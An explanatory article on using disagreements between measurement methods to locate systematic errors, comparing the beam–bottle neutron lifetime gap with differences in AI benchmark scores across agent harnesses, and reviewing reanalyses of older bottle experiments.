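# Comparing Two Measurement Methods to Find Systematic Errors: Neutron Lifetimes and AI Benchmark Scores

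## Neutron lifetimes and benchmark scores as measurements

A neutron inside a stable nucleus can last forever, but a free neutron decays after about fifteen minutes into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Physicists measure this lifetime in two main ways, and the results differ by about ten seconds, several times more than the stated uncertainties would explain. People who test AI models see a discrepancy that looks similar. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, and a model works on those tasks inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and controls when it stops. The same model can score differently on the same tasks in two harnesses.

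Physicists treat a disagreement between methods as a clue to a hidden error. If running the same benchmark through two harnesses gives different scores, the difference might reveal an error in one of the harnesses, just as the disagreement between neutron lifetime measurements might reveal an error in one of the experiments.

The neutron case is not a tidy precedent, because nobody has explained the gap between the "beam" and "bottle" results. Contrary to a common account, physicists did not resolve it by finding a mistake in the bottle experiments. They did find a scattering error in some older ones, but correcting it moved those results further from the beam results. *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, November 2026) still called the gap "an open anomaly."

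### Kinds of error

If you weigh a suitcase five times on a bathroom scale, you might get 20.3, 20.7, 20.4, 20.1 and 20.5 kg. The suitcase's mass is the measurand, the quantity you are trying to determine. The readings differ because of random error. Averaging more readings reduces the effect of this error, and taking four times as many halves the uncertainty of the average.

Now suppose the scale shows half a kilogram with nothing on it. Every reading is then half a kilogram too high. This is a systematic error, a shift that repeating the same procedure does not remove. You can't find it by comparing the five readings with each other, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

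The average of the five readings is 20.4 kg, and their scatter gives it a standard uncertainty, or sigma, of 0.1 kg. If the only error is random, the true value lies within one sigma of the result about 68% of the time and within two sigma about 95% of the time. Suppose the airport's scale then gives 19.9 ± 0.1 kg. The two results differ by 0.5 kg, and the uncertainty of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties, or about 0.14 kg. The gap is therefore about 3.5 sigma. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in two thousand comparisons, so something is probably wrong with a scale or with a stated uncertainty.

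In a real experiment, the stated uncertainty also includes an allowance for systematic errors that the experimenters know about and have tried to estimate, but it can't cover errors nobody has thought of.

### Two ways to time a neutron

Free neutrons decay at random, and the number left in a large group falls exponentially. If there are N₀ neutrons at the start, N₀e^(−t/τ) remain after a time t. The measurand is τ, the mean lifetime, after which about 37% of the neutrons remain. This lifetime also helps determine how much helium the early universe produced, as Loverde, Saravanan and Weiner (2026) explain in *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck*.

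In the bottle method, experimenters trap ultracold neutrons, wait, and count the survivors, repeating the count after different waiting times. The neutrons move at only a few metres per second, slowly enough for a suitable wall or a magnetic field to hold them. In magnetic traps, they never touch a wall. *BL3* (Wietfeldt, 2025) gives the lifetime as (t₁ − t₀) / ln(N₀/N₁), where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of neutrons counted at time t₀ and a later time t₁. Only the ratio of the counts matters, so a detector that misses a tenth of the neutrons every time still gives the right answer. The average from magnetic bottles is 877.8 ± 0.3 s, according to CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026). The most precise of these experiments, UCNτ at Los Alamos National Laboratory, confines neutrons with magnetism and gravity. The laboratory is working on an upgrade intended to reduce the uncertainty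 to 0.1 s.

In the beam method, neutrons stream through an apparatus and a very few decay on the way. Experimenters calculate the lifetime by dividing the number of neutrons inside the apparatus at any moment by the number of decays per second. With 8,800 neutrons inside and ten decays a second, the lifetime would be 880 s. *Detection of Molecular Hydrogen in a Proton Trap* (Caylor, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes the version at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Voltages at both ends of a tube and a strong magnetic field along it hold the protons that the decays leave behind. Periodically, the experimenters lower the voltage at one end, and the protons travel to a detector. Further down the beam, the neutrons cross a thin layer containing lithium-6, which captures a small fraction of them and releases charged particles that are easy to count. Ratios can't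 correct for a faulty detector in this method, so the experimenters need to know what share of the protons and what share of the neutrons they detect. CERN Courier gives the average from beam experiments as 888.1 ± 2.0 s.

The gap is 10.3 s and the combined uncertainty is about 2.0 s, almost all of it from the beam side, so the disagreement is about 5 sigma. Silagadze uses slightly older averages, 878.4 and 888.0 s, and gets 4.6 sigma. The disagreement is hard to see in the standard reference value. Particle Data Group's *n Mean Life* gives 878.3 ± 0.4 s, an average of eight ultracold-neutron results that leaves out the best beam result. Including that result would raise the average only to 878.6 s, because its uncertainty of around two seconds gives it little weight next to the much more precise results.

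In these comparisons, "beam" means experiments that count protons. A newer beam experiment at J-PARC, a Japanese research centre, counts electrons instead and gives a lifetime of 877.2 s. *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (Abele, Amaral and colleagues, 2025) describes this result as consistent with the bottle experiments, but its systematic uncertainty of about 4 s is too large to resolve the disagreement between beam and bottle measurements.

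The easiest mistake to make in either method is to lose particles without noticing. In a bottle, a neutron that leaks out or disappears into a wall is missing from the final count, just as if it had decayed, so the measured lifetime comes out too short. The rates of decay and loss add up, so if the true lifetime were 888.1 s, even a leak through which a neutron took 21 hours on average to escape would lower the measured lifetime to 877.8 s. For traps with walls, experimenters usually vary the trap's shape to change how often neutrons hit the walls, then extrapolate to no collisions, as *A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* (2026) explains.

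In a proton-counting beam experiment, a hidden loss has the opposite effect. If protons go missing, the experimenters count too few decays for the number of neutrons and get too long a lifetime, as Caylor and colleagues point out. If the true lifetime were 877.8 s, missing one proton in 86 would raise the result to 888.1 s.

This arithmetic shows why the gap is hard to interpret, because neutrons escaping from bottles and protons lost in beam experiments would both produce a gap in the direction physicists see. It is not evidence that either loss happens. The gap may also come from an effect that is not a mistake, such as a kind of decay that leaves no proton.

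### One benchmark task inside a harness

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 programming tasks built from real problem reports in open-source software projects. In each task, the model has to change the project's code to fix the problem. A language model on its own only produces text from text, so it needs a harness to open files or run anything. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) defines the harness as everything around the model, including its instructions, its tools and the method for shortening the conversation when it grows too long.

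Many papers call an agent harness a scaffold. SWE-bench also uses "harness" for the program that runs its test. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to test it, from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act. The two-harness comparisons discussed here change the agent harness and keep the model, tasks and marking the same.

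Liu and Han ran seven models through three harnesses: Claude Code, a commercial product from the AI company Anthropic; OpenCode, an open-source product; and mini-SWE-agent, a program whose core is about 100 lines long. If the task is to fix a calendar library that mishandles leap years, for example, the testing software starts a container, a sealed-off computing environment with a copy of the faulty project.

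The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the problem report. Harnesses differ even in this first step. The instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

The model might reply with a tool call, such as a request to search the project for the word "February". The harness has to recognise the request, run the search in the container, add the result to the conversation and send it all back to the model. In mini-SWE-agent the only tool is a command line, whereas the other two harnesses have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. If the model garbles a request, the harness may return an error message, try again or give up, depending on how its developers wrote it. Each round of request and response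 is called a step, and a hard task can take over a hundred steps.

A model receives text from earlier steps only if the harness sends it again, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. Claude Code and OpenCode therefore compact the conversation automatically when it gets long. If the line that explained the leap-year bug is lost, the model has to find it again or do without it. The mini-SWE-agent harness doesn't compact the conversation, so an attempt ends when the conversation no longer fits.

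Otherwise the attempt ends when the model signals that the job is finished or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or output. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, count stopping as a harness decision, along with everything from building the prompt to handling errors.

Liu and Han then grade each task as passed or failed by running the benchmark's own tests on the changed code. They grade attempts that hit a limit the same way, and exclude an attempt only if the testing equipment broke down. The score is the share of tasks passed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 422 of 447 tasks in their larger set, or about 94%.

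Scores have random error too. When Liu and Han ran that same model and harness three times, unchanged, on 45 especially hard tasks, the model passed 36, 37 and 36 of them. A harness can also cause systematic error, as a leak does. If it keeps cutting off answers that would have been right, the score will be too low, and repeating the run will not correct it. Researchers disagree about how much harnesses affect scores in practice, with reported differences ranging from undetectable to tens of points.

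A harness can also produce a low score while working exactly as its developers intended, if it gets less out of a model than another harness would. Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test. They may rewrite the instructions, add a better search tool, allow more steps or let the model reason for longer. Liu and Han, for instance, set reasoning effort to "high" in all three harnesses for the two models that offered the setting in all three.

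A model's benchmark score can depend on how well the harness draws out its abilities, a problem neutron physicists don't have. The choice of measurand therefore matters a great deal for a benchmark. A score from a clumsy harness is too low if testers want to know the best a model can do, but it may be exactly right if they want to know how the model does in that harness.

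## What a disagreement between two methods shows

Call the true neutron lifetime T. Each result is T plus the systematic error of the method, plus whatever random error remains after averaging. With m for the method error and r for the random error, the two results are

beam = T + m₁ + r₁

bottle = T + m₂ + r₂

and subtracting one from the other gives

beam − bottle = (m₁ − m₂) + (r₁ − r₂).

T cancels, so physicists can compare the methods without knowing the true lifetime. But the comparison gives them only the difference between the two method errors. If T were 5 s shorter and both method errors were 5 s larger, the two experiments would produce the same numbers.

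Many pairs of method errors would produce the 5-sigma neutron gap of 10.3 s, including these:

| Beam error | Bottle error | True lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| +10 s | 0 s | about 878 s |
| 0 s | −10 s | about 888 s |
| +15 s | +5 s | about 873 s |

The two errors differ by 10 s in every row, so the results fit all three rows equally well. In the last row, both methods overestimate the true lifetime.

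The statistician W. J. Youden argued in *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants* (1961) that the true value has only a one-half chance of lying between two results if each is as likely to be too high as too low. This is the same as the chance of getting one head and one tail from two coin tosses. With a third result, the chance that the true value lies within their range rises to three quarters. The chance may be higher for a pair of bottle and beam measurements of the neutron lifetime, because lost neutrons make bottle results too short and lost protons make beam results too long, but only if such losses are the main errors.

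The beam and bottle averages differ by 10.3 s. If the methods measure the same thing, at least one average must be off by at least half of that, or roughly 5 s. An error of that size is over twice the stated uncertainty of the beam average and about 17 times that of the bottle average.

### From a gap to a faulty part

To get from "the methods disagree" to "the error lies in this part of this method", you need four premises:

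1. Both methods measure the same quantity.
2. The methods don't share their errors.
3. The gap is larger than random error would produce.
4. Experimenters can vary the parts of a method one at a time.

There is a serious objection to each of them.

If about 1.2% of free neutrons decayed without leaving a proton, both methods could work perfectly and still give lifetimes 10 s apart, because the proton-counting experiments would miss those decays. CERN Courier reports that other studies have largely excluded explanations of this kind, so an experimental error is the more likely cause.

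Psychologists cannot assume as easily that two methods measure the same quantity. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait, such as honesty, and a method of measuring it, such as a questionnaire. Method variance is the paper's term for differences between scores that come from the method rather than the trait.

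One of their examples is a 1937 study of rats. Hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When the experimenter repeated either test, the new scores correlated about as strongly with the old ones. Yet hunger scores from the wheel had a correlation of only 0.48 with hunger scores from a different apparatus, an obstruction box. The wheel may have mostly measured how much a rat runs, whether it was hungry or thirsty.

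The hunger scores alone could not have revealed this, which is why Campbell and Fiske asked for at least two traits as well as at least two methods. Their approach reveals different errors than subtraction does in the neutron case. Adding ten points to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so correlations do not detect a constant shift, but they are sensitive to method errors that vary from one subject to the next.

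Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations when two methods of measuring a trait give unrelated results: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or there is no single trait and the responses depend on the particular test. The third is implausible for the neutron lifetime, but it is much less clear whether a model has a score independent of its harness.

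A shared error is a systematic error that affects both methods by the same amount, so it disappears when you subtract one result from the other. If someone had adjusted the bathroom scale and the airport's scale using the same faulty weight, the two scales would agree on the wrong mass for the suitcase. In the last row of the table above, 5 s of the error is shared. If physicists found and removed the other 10 s, the two methods would agree on a lifetime that was still 5 s too long.

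It is often hard to know whether two methods share an error. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, cites the philosopher William Bechtel's point that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an existing one, which can build the old technique's mistakes into the new one. Beam and bottle experiments have little equipment in common, so a large shared error seems less likely. If two harnesses stop a model after the same number of steps, that limit is an obvious possible source of shared error.

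Even the premise about random error, which looks safest, depends on the stated uncertainties, and these are often too small. If they are right, chance would produce a 5-sigma gap less than once in a million comparisons. But Youden observed that when two laboratories measured the same physical constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors.

Youden also offered an explanation. Suppose an apparatus has ten components, and each shifts the result by one unit, up or down at random. Repeating the measurement doesn't average these shifts out, because each component shifts every measurement by the same amount. In about one such apparatus in nine, the shifts add up to six units or more in either direction. An experimenter who knows that every component is accurate to one unit may not expect an error that large.

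A 5-sigma gap between two methods is good evidence that at least one stated uncertainty is too small. It is weaker evidence that one part of a method is broken, because several small errors may happen to add up to the gap.

The remaining premise is that experimenters can vary the parts one at a time. Youden describes how researchers at Canada's National Research Council measured the acceleration due to gravity, making 32 drops with one ruler and 32 with another. The averages differed by 0.0015 cm/s², nearly eight times the uncertainty of the difference, and Youden attributes this to the rulers. However, the accompanying chart dates one set of drops to August 1958 and the other to December 1959, so anything else that changed in those sixteen months could have contributed.

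Changing one part at a time is also inefficient. Suppose an apparatus has a ruler, a thermometer and a resistor, and you have a spare of each. You could make one run with the original parts and then three more, each with a different pair of spares. To find the effect of the ruler, you compare the average of the two runs that used the spare ruler with the average of the two that didn't. The spare thermometer and the spare resistor each appear once on each side of this comparison, so their effects cancel. The same four runs also give the effects of the thermometer and the resistor. A larger version of this plan can test seven parts in eight runs, and Youden calculated that it needs only a quarter of the usual number of measurements.

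The plan works only if swapping one part has the same effect whatever the other parts are. This assumption is reasonable when swapping two nearly identical rulers but, as Youden acknowledged, much less so for the larger changes that biologists and chemists make. Giving a harness a new search tool is also a large change, so the assumption is less reasonable there too.

### Four ways to locate an error

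Philosophers differ on how much scientists can learn from conflicting results. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) called a mismatch "an almost magical opportunity for discovery." If two instruments measure the same thing, any difference between their results must come from how each instrument responds to it, so scientists can use the difference to learn about the instruments.

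Stegenga is less hopeful, and uses influenza as an example. Clinicians tended to believe that it spreads only by contact, since outbreaks rarely scatter over long distances and staff almost never catch it from patients they haven't cared for closely. Mathematical models suggested that it could travel through the air, and so did a case where one passenger infected many others on a grounded plane. Having several kinds of evidence didn't settle the question, and health officials still had to decide which masks to recommend. Stegenga argues that when the evidence conflicts, the advice to use many methods is "worse than useless", because the variety of methods created the problem.

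The disagreement is partly about how much scientists know to begin with. Wimsatt accepts that how much they can learn about the source of a difference "is in direct proportion to what we already know." Physicists can at least take their apparatus apart, whereas nobody can transfer a part of a doctor's clinical experience to a mathematical model.

The cause of a disagreement may take years to find, or may never be found. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of how often scientific measurements miss by more than their stated errors, describes a case of each kind at NIST. Several of the institute's measurements of radioactive half-lives disagreed with other results for years before anyone discovered that a ring for positioning the samples had been slowly slipping. A NIST measurement of Planck's constant also disagreed with other results. The group's newer measurements were not anomalous, but a whole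 new research team checked every component and system without finding what had caused the earlier disagreement.

There are four main ways to look for a method error. The simplest is to vary a setting within a single method. The true lifetime of a neutron doesn't depend on how physicists set up their equipment, so if the result changes when they change a setting, the method error must have changed. The physicist N. E. Dorsey, whom Youden quotes, advised experimenters to change every condition that might matter, and some that seemed not to, and to make each change much larger than any likely to happen by accident. Bottle experimenters do something similar when they change the shape of the trap.

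This approach can find an error without a second method, but it misses errors that stay the same at every setting. It can also reveal a problem without explaining it. In *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (2024), Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues took data at two gas pressures and with two versions of the device that divides the beam into bunches. The results from the four combinations differed by more than their uncertainties readily explain, and the researchers could not determine why.

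A hybrid method, which shares some parts with each of the two disagreeing methods, can narrow the search. Suppose two laboratories each prepare a sample of the same drink and measure its sugar with an analyser, and laboratory A gets a higher figure than laboratory B. If A's prepared sample is then put through B's analyser, the difference probably arises in the analysers if the result matches B's figure, and in the preparation if it matches A's. Either way, the test doesn't show which laboratory is wrong. For example, if the difference is in the analysers, A's might read too high or B's too low. The J-PARC experiment is a partial hybrid, since it keeps the beam but counts electrons instead of protons.

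To find out which method is wrong, experimenters can test a method on something whose true value, T, they already know. Subtracting T from the result leaves m + r, the error of that method alone, so they can detect a large error without a second laboratory's result. *Not Normal* describes a comparison of measurements of radioactivity in water in which one laboratory reported 139,352 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31.

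No one has a supply of neutrons with a known lifetime, so physicists test parts of the apparatus instead. CERN Courier describes "huge efforts" at NIST, especially to calibrate the detector that counts neutrons in the beam. But a calibration can also be wrong. Youden complained that experimenters could easily push responsibility onto whoever supplied their thermometers and weights, and wanted them to test the supplied values by using more than one of each.

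If many laboratories measure the same samples, the middle of their results can serve as an estimate of the unknown true value. EMEP's *Youden plots*, a guide from a European air-pollution monitoring programme, describes a chart that uses this estimate. Each point shows one laboratory's results for two similar samples. Random errors scatter the points across all four quarters of the chart. If a laboratory has a systematic error, its results tend to be too high on both samples or too low on both, so systematic errors stretch the points along a diagonal. This makes an unusual laboratory easy to spot. But if most of the laboratories share an error, the middle is wrong too, and the unusual laboratory may be correct.

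The remaining option is to compare the results with an independent prediction. In the standard theory of particle physics, the neutron lifetime depends on two quantities that physicists can measure in other ways: V_ud, which describes how strongly the force that causes the decay connects two types of quark, and λ, the ratio of two coupling strengths. Calculating the lifetime from these quantities doesn't require storing neutrons in a bottle or counting protons from a beam, so it avoids the errors those steps might introduce.

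The prediction can also have errors, though. Fuwa and colleagues note that after a theoretical revision in 2018, V_ud and its related quantities failed a consistency test by more than 2 sigma. If the predicted lifetime agreed with the bottle result, it would be evidence against the beam result only to the extent that physicists trusted the theory and the measurements used in it. Wimsatt quotes the philosopher Clark Glymour, who warned that scientists could blame the wrong assumption in such a case. Glymour's only remedy was to test as many assumptions as possible in as many different ways as possible.

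### When two methods agree

If the beam and bottle results matched perfectly, that would show only that m₁ and m₂ were about equal. Both could be zero, 5 s or 50 s.

There is still a good argument for trusting agreement between very different methods. You can't check a microscope's image of a blood platelet with your naked eye, but Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), as Stegenga summarises him, that we have more reason to believe a structure in a cell is real when different types of microscope show it. It would be an odd coincidence if unrelated instruments all produced the same false image.

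Two instruments are more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they are related in some way that nobody has noticed. Wimsatt gives an example from evolutionary biology, where researchers had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, which is natural selection acting on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all of the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

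Wade re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared. Every model made at least three, and five models made them all. Each assumption alone worked strongly against group selection. Much of the agreement between the models came from repeating the same mistakes, although it had looked like strong evidence because biologists on both sides of the debate had built the models.

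Something similar may have happened with the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. Biologists saw it under the electron microscope after preparing their samples in several ways, and some cited this variety as evidence that it was real. They now consider it an artefact of the procedure. Stegenga uses the case to show that several methods can agree on a false conclusion, though other philosophers have disputed this account of what happened.

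Philosophers have tried to use definitions of statistical independence to specify how different two methods must be for their agreement to mean much. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), finds those definitions unsatisfactory and proposes a more practical test. A new method adds something if it could rule out an explanation that the earlier results left open. If you suspect that neutrons are disappearing into the walls of a bottle, a matching result from a second bottle with the same walls does little to remove the suspicion, but one from a magnetic trap does much more, because the neutrons in it never touch a wall.

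## The scattering error found in bottle experiments

Until the mid-2000s, the most precise bottle and beam experiments roughly agreed on a neutron lifetime of about 886 s. Then a new bottle experiment gave a result seven seconds shorter. Physicists rechecked the older bottle experiments and found mistakes in their corrections for neutrons lost at the walls.

### Removing the losses at the walls

An ultracold neutron in a bottle hits a wall about ten times a second. Each time, there is a small chance that the wall absorbs the neutron or warms it enough to escape. The storage time, after which 37% of the neutrons remain in the bottle, is therefore shorter than the lifetime. The two are related by

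1/storage time = 1/lifetime + wall-loss rate.

The wall-loss rate is the chance of loss per bounce multiplied by the number of bounces per second. A neutron bounces more often if it is fast or if its mean free path, the average distance between bounces, is short. For neutrons that fill a trap evenly and fly in all directions, the mean free path is 4V/S, where V is the trap's volume and S is the area of its walls. In a box measuring 30 by 40 by 55 cm, it is about 26 cm. Shortening the box from 55 cm to 10 cm reduces the mean free path to about 13 cm, so the neutrons hit the walls about twice as often.

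Experimenters measure the storage time in traps of different shapes and plot 1/(storage time) against 1/(mean free path). They draw a straight line through the points and extend it to where 1/(mean free path) is zero, which represents a trap so large that neutrons never reach a wall. The height of the line there is 1/lifetime.

In this invented example, the true lifetime is 880 s, so neutrons decay at a rate of 0.001136 per second. A large trap also loses neutrons to its walls at 0.0001 per second. A small trap, with half the mean free path, loses them at 0.0002 per second. The table shows what happens if one or both traps also have a hidden leak of 0.00001 per second.

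| Hidden leak | Storage time, large trap | Storage time, small trap | Extrapolated lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 809 s | 748 s | 880 s |
| Small trap only | 809 s | 743 s | 888 s |
| Large trap only | 802 s | 748 s | 865 s |
| Both traps | 802 s | 743 s | 872 s |

If neither trap leaks, the total loss rate is 0.0001 per second lower in the large trap than in the small one. The large trap has half as many collisions, so removing the rest should lower its rate by another 0.0001 and leave only the decay rate. If a leak in the small trap adds 0.00001 per second, the difference between the traps becomes 0.00011. The experimenters then subtract too much from the large trap's rate and get a lifetime 8 s too long.

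Lost neutrons always shorten the storage time, but they can lengthen the lifetime that experimenters calculate from it. This happens when the small trap loses more neutrons than its extra collisions account for.

### MAMBO I

MAMBO I, at the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble, was one of the first precise bottle experiments. *Neutron Lifetime Measured with Stored Ultracold Neutrons* (Mampe, Ageron and colleagues, 1989) describes a glass box with a movable rear wall, which let the experimenters change its length. They coated the glass with Fomblin, a fluorinated oil that seals small gaps. Because a liquid constantly renews its surface, they expected every part of the wall to lose neutrons at the same rate.

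The straight-line method is exact only if all the neutrons have the same speed. Fast neutrons hit the walls more often and are more likely to be lost at each hit, so they disappear first and the loss rate falls during storage. After ten minutes, a small box would have lost more of its fast neutrons than a large one, and the two would no longer be comparable. Mampe and colleagues therefore scaled the storage time to the mean free path. If the mean free path in one box was half as long, they stored the neutrons for half the time, so that neutrons of a given speed made the same number of bounces in both.

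They also corrected for gravity, which makes neutrons hit the floor harder than the roof, and for small differences between the neutrons that entered boxes of different sizes. Together these corrections added about 9 s to the results from the longest storage times. The final lifetime was 887.6 ± 3 s.

The team tested this result by changing the temperature, the pump and the surface of the rear wall. The lifetime stayed the same within their errors once the neutrons had been stored for long enough. The points still lay on a straight line when they shortened the box to 1.2 cm. They also considered the effect that later proved to be a problem, in which neutrons gain a little energy when they bounce off the oil, and concluded that scaling the storage times accounted for it.

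### A shorter lifetime from Gravitrap

Gravitrap, the experiment that disagreed, uses a vessel with a window in its side. Experimenters let neutrons in with the window at the bottom, then rotate the vessel until the window is at the top. The neutrons are too slow to climb that high, so gravity keeps them in.

Serebrov, Varlamov and colleagues describe two such vessels in *Neutron lifetime measurements using gravitationally trapped ultracold neutrons*. One was wide and nearly spherical, and the other was a narrow cylinder in which neutrons hit the walls about 2.5 times as often. The team coated both with a fluorinated oil and froze it at −160°C. The chance of losing a neutron was about two in a million per bounce, so wall losses were about 1% of the decay rate. The best storage time was about 872 s, and the extrapolation added about 5 s. After a small correction for leftover gas, the lifetime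 was 878.5 ± 0.8 s.

The average of earlier measurements was 885.7 ± 0.8 s, about 6.5 sigma from Gravitrap's result. That average depended mostly on a bottle experiment that Arzumanov, Bondarenko and colleagues published in 2000. They obtained 885.4 ± 0.9 (random) ± 0.4 (systematic) s after an extrapolation of more than 100 s. A 5% error in a 120 s correction would shift the lifetime by 6 s, but Gravitrap's wall losses would have to be more than twice what its team measured to bring its result up to the old average.

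The team checked the coating by applying it to a vessel lined with titanium, which cannot hold ultracold neutrons, so they would escape through any bare patch. The storage time was still 869 s, and the team calculated that the oil left less than a millionth of the surface bare. To measure the effect of leftover gas, they first improved the vacuum, but the storage time changed by 0.2 ± 0.6 s, a result too imprecise to be much use. They then made the vacuum 160 times worse and extrapolated back, which gave a correction of 0.4 s with an uncertainty of 0.02 s.

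An earlier experiment with the same apparatus gave a lifetime of 888.4 s, using a coating of frozen oxygen that left about 1% of the surface bare. Serebrov and colleagues suspect that the oxygen covered the narrow vessel less well than the wide one. The extra loss would have made the measured lifetime too long, as in the invented example, but they had too little data to test this. The Particle Data Group now lists the 888.4 s result as withdrawn.

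For several years, the official average omitted the new result because it was so different, even though the disagreement made the average suspect. Serebrov and the physicist A. K. Fomin, who also worked on Gravitrap, looked for possible errors in the older experiments.

### Simulating MAMBO I

In *Monte Carlo simulation of the experiment MAMBO I*, Serebrov and Fomin (2008) tracked simulated neutrons from bounce to bounce inside a box like the real one. They set the neutron lifetime in the program, calculated a lifetime from the simulated counts in the same way as from the real ones, and compared the result with the value they had set. This tests the method against a known true value, but the test's reliability depends on how accurately the simulation models the experiment.

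They were looking for the effects of neutrons that were too fast and of quasi-elastic scattering. Some of the neutrons that entered MAMBO I were faster than the oil could reliably hold. The oil reflects neutrons moving at up to about 4.5 metres per second, but only the part of the speed directed into the wall counts, so a slightly faster neutron can survive for a long time if it keeps hitting the walls at an angle. In quasi-elastic scattering, a neutron gains or loses a little energy as it bounces. Heat keeps tiny waves moving across the surface of the liquid oil, and these waves can speed a neutron up past the limit or slow it down.

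Serebrov and Fomin ran the simulation with and without each effect. Without either, gravity made the extrapolated lifetime 7.5 s too short, close to the correction that Mampe and colleagues had applied. Including the overly fast neutrons made the extrapolated lifetime much longer for short storage times but barely changed it for long ones, because most of these neutrons had escaped by then.

When they also included quasi-elastic scattering, the difference never vanished, because the waves kept pushing more neutrons over the limit. The result levelled off several seconds above the value gravity alone would have given. Mampe and colleagues' results had also levelled off. According to *A New World Average Value for the Neutron Lifetime* (Serebrov and Fomin, 2010), the group took this as a sign that the fast neutrons were gone and the result was reliable.

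Gravity and scattering shifted the result in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancelled. Before correction for gravity, MAMBO I's results from the two longest ranges of storage time were 878.0 and 878.5 s. Correcting for gravity raised them to about 887 s. Correcting for scattering as well lowered them to just under 882 s.

The 2008 simulation gave a total correction of −7.2 s and a lifetime of 880.4 s. The 2010 paper changed these to −6.0 ± 1.6 s and 881.6 s, mainly by leaving out storage times under 450 s, where the result depended heavily on how neutrons entered the box.

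Serebrov and Fomin had to guess some of the simulation's inputs. They did not know the temperature of the original experiment, so they assumed 10°C, and they knew the initial range of neutron speeds only roughly. They could not fully reproduce a plot from the 1989 paper, but they reproduced how the extrapolated lifetime changed with storage time. They were also defending their own experiment. In the 2008 paper, they wrote that an official correction was up to the original team.

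### Other errors in the 2000 experiment

Serebrov and colleagues at first suspected that the same scattering effect might explain Arzumanov and colleagues' result, which had dominated the old average, since that experiment also used liquid Fomblin. But when Serebrov and Fomin simulated the experiment, the main problems they reported were in its shutters and detectors.

Its vessel was one horizontal cylinder inside another. Neutrons could be stored in the inner cylinder or in the 2.5 cm gap around it, where they were lost to the walls about five times as fast. Detectors around the vessel counted neutrons that escaped after the walls had warmed them. The team used these counts to measure the wall losses, so they plotted the total loss rate against the rate of warming instead of the inverse mean free path. They didn't need to know what share of the warmed neutrons the detectors caught, provided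 it was the same for both storage spaces.

Serebrov and Fomin found that it was not. The detectors ran along the sides of the vessel but did not cover its ends. The inner cylinder has two ends, but the gap around it has four end surfaces in their model, and these stick out further. The detectors therefore missed more of the neutrons from the gap, which made the line on the plot too steep and the lifetime 2.1 s too long. The original team had noticed this effect but, according to Serebrov and Fomin, corrected for it in the wrong direction, which added another 0.6 s.

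The shutters contributed about 2.8 s. When the experimenters emptied the inner cylinder, its shutters moved into the neutrons and gave some of them enough energy to be lost. When they emptied the gap, the shutters moved away from the neutrons. Graphs in a doctoral thesis on the experiment show peaks that Serebrov and Fomin attribute to neutrons heated by the shutters. These peaks appear only for the inner cylinder.

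The total correction of −5.5 s gave a new result of 879.9 s. The systematic uncertainty rose from 0.4 to 2.4 s because Serebrov and Fomin did not know exactly how the shutters moved or what length of the detectors was sensitive. The original uncertainty of 0.4 s would have required knowing the wall losses to better than half a percent, because the extrapolation was over 100 s.

### Reanalyses by other physicists

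Unlike some other recalculations of MAMBO I, Lamoreaux's found that the correction to the 1989 result was insignificant. The calculation, in *Possible Systematic Effects in Fomblin Coated Storage Cell Neutron Lifetime Measurements*, combined gravity, ordinary wall losses and scattering from surface waves.

Two members of the original MAMBO I team and three other physicists then developed a more detailed theory of the oil's surface (Steyerl, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2012, *Quasielastic scattering in the interaction of ultracold neutrons with a liquid wall*). Earlier calculations had included neutrons that scattering pushed over the speed limit, but not those it brought back under. Steyerl and colleagues included both and found that overly fast neutrons disappeared from the box more slowly than the 1989 analysis had assumed. This reduced the correction to the raw result from 8.8 s to 3.7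 s, and the lifetime from 887.6 ± 3 s to 882.5 ± 2.1 s.

This is better evidence than the simulation by Serebrov and Fomin alone, because two of the people who corrected the result had originally produced it. The evidence isn't entirely independent, since Steyerl had also taken part in the Gravitrap measurements.

Arzumanov, Bondarenko and colleagues (2012) also corrected their own result in *Analysis and correction of the measurement of the neutron lifetime*, lowering it from 885.4 to 881.6 s and raising the systematic uncertainty from 0.4 to 1.9 s.

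| Experiment | Original result | Serebrov and Fomin | Correction involving the original team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMBO I | 887.6 s | 881.6 s | 882.5 s |
| Arzumanov and colleagues | 885.4 s | 879.9 s | 881.6 s |

All these corrections came after Gravitrap, when everyone knew which way the older results would have to move to agree with it. This is a weakness because people looking for a reason why a result is too high may stop once they have brought it down far enough.

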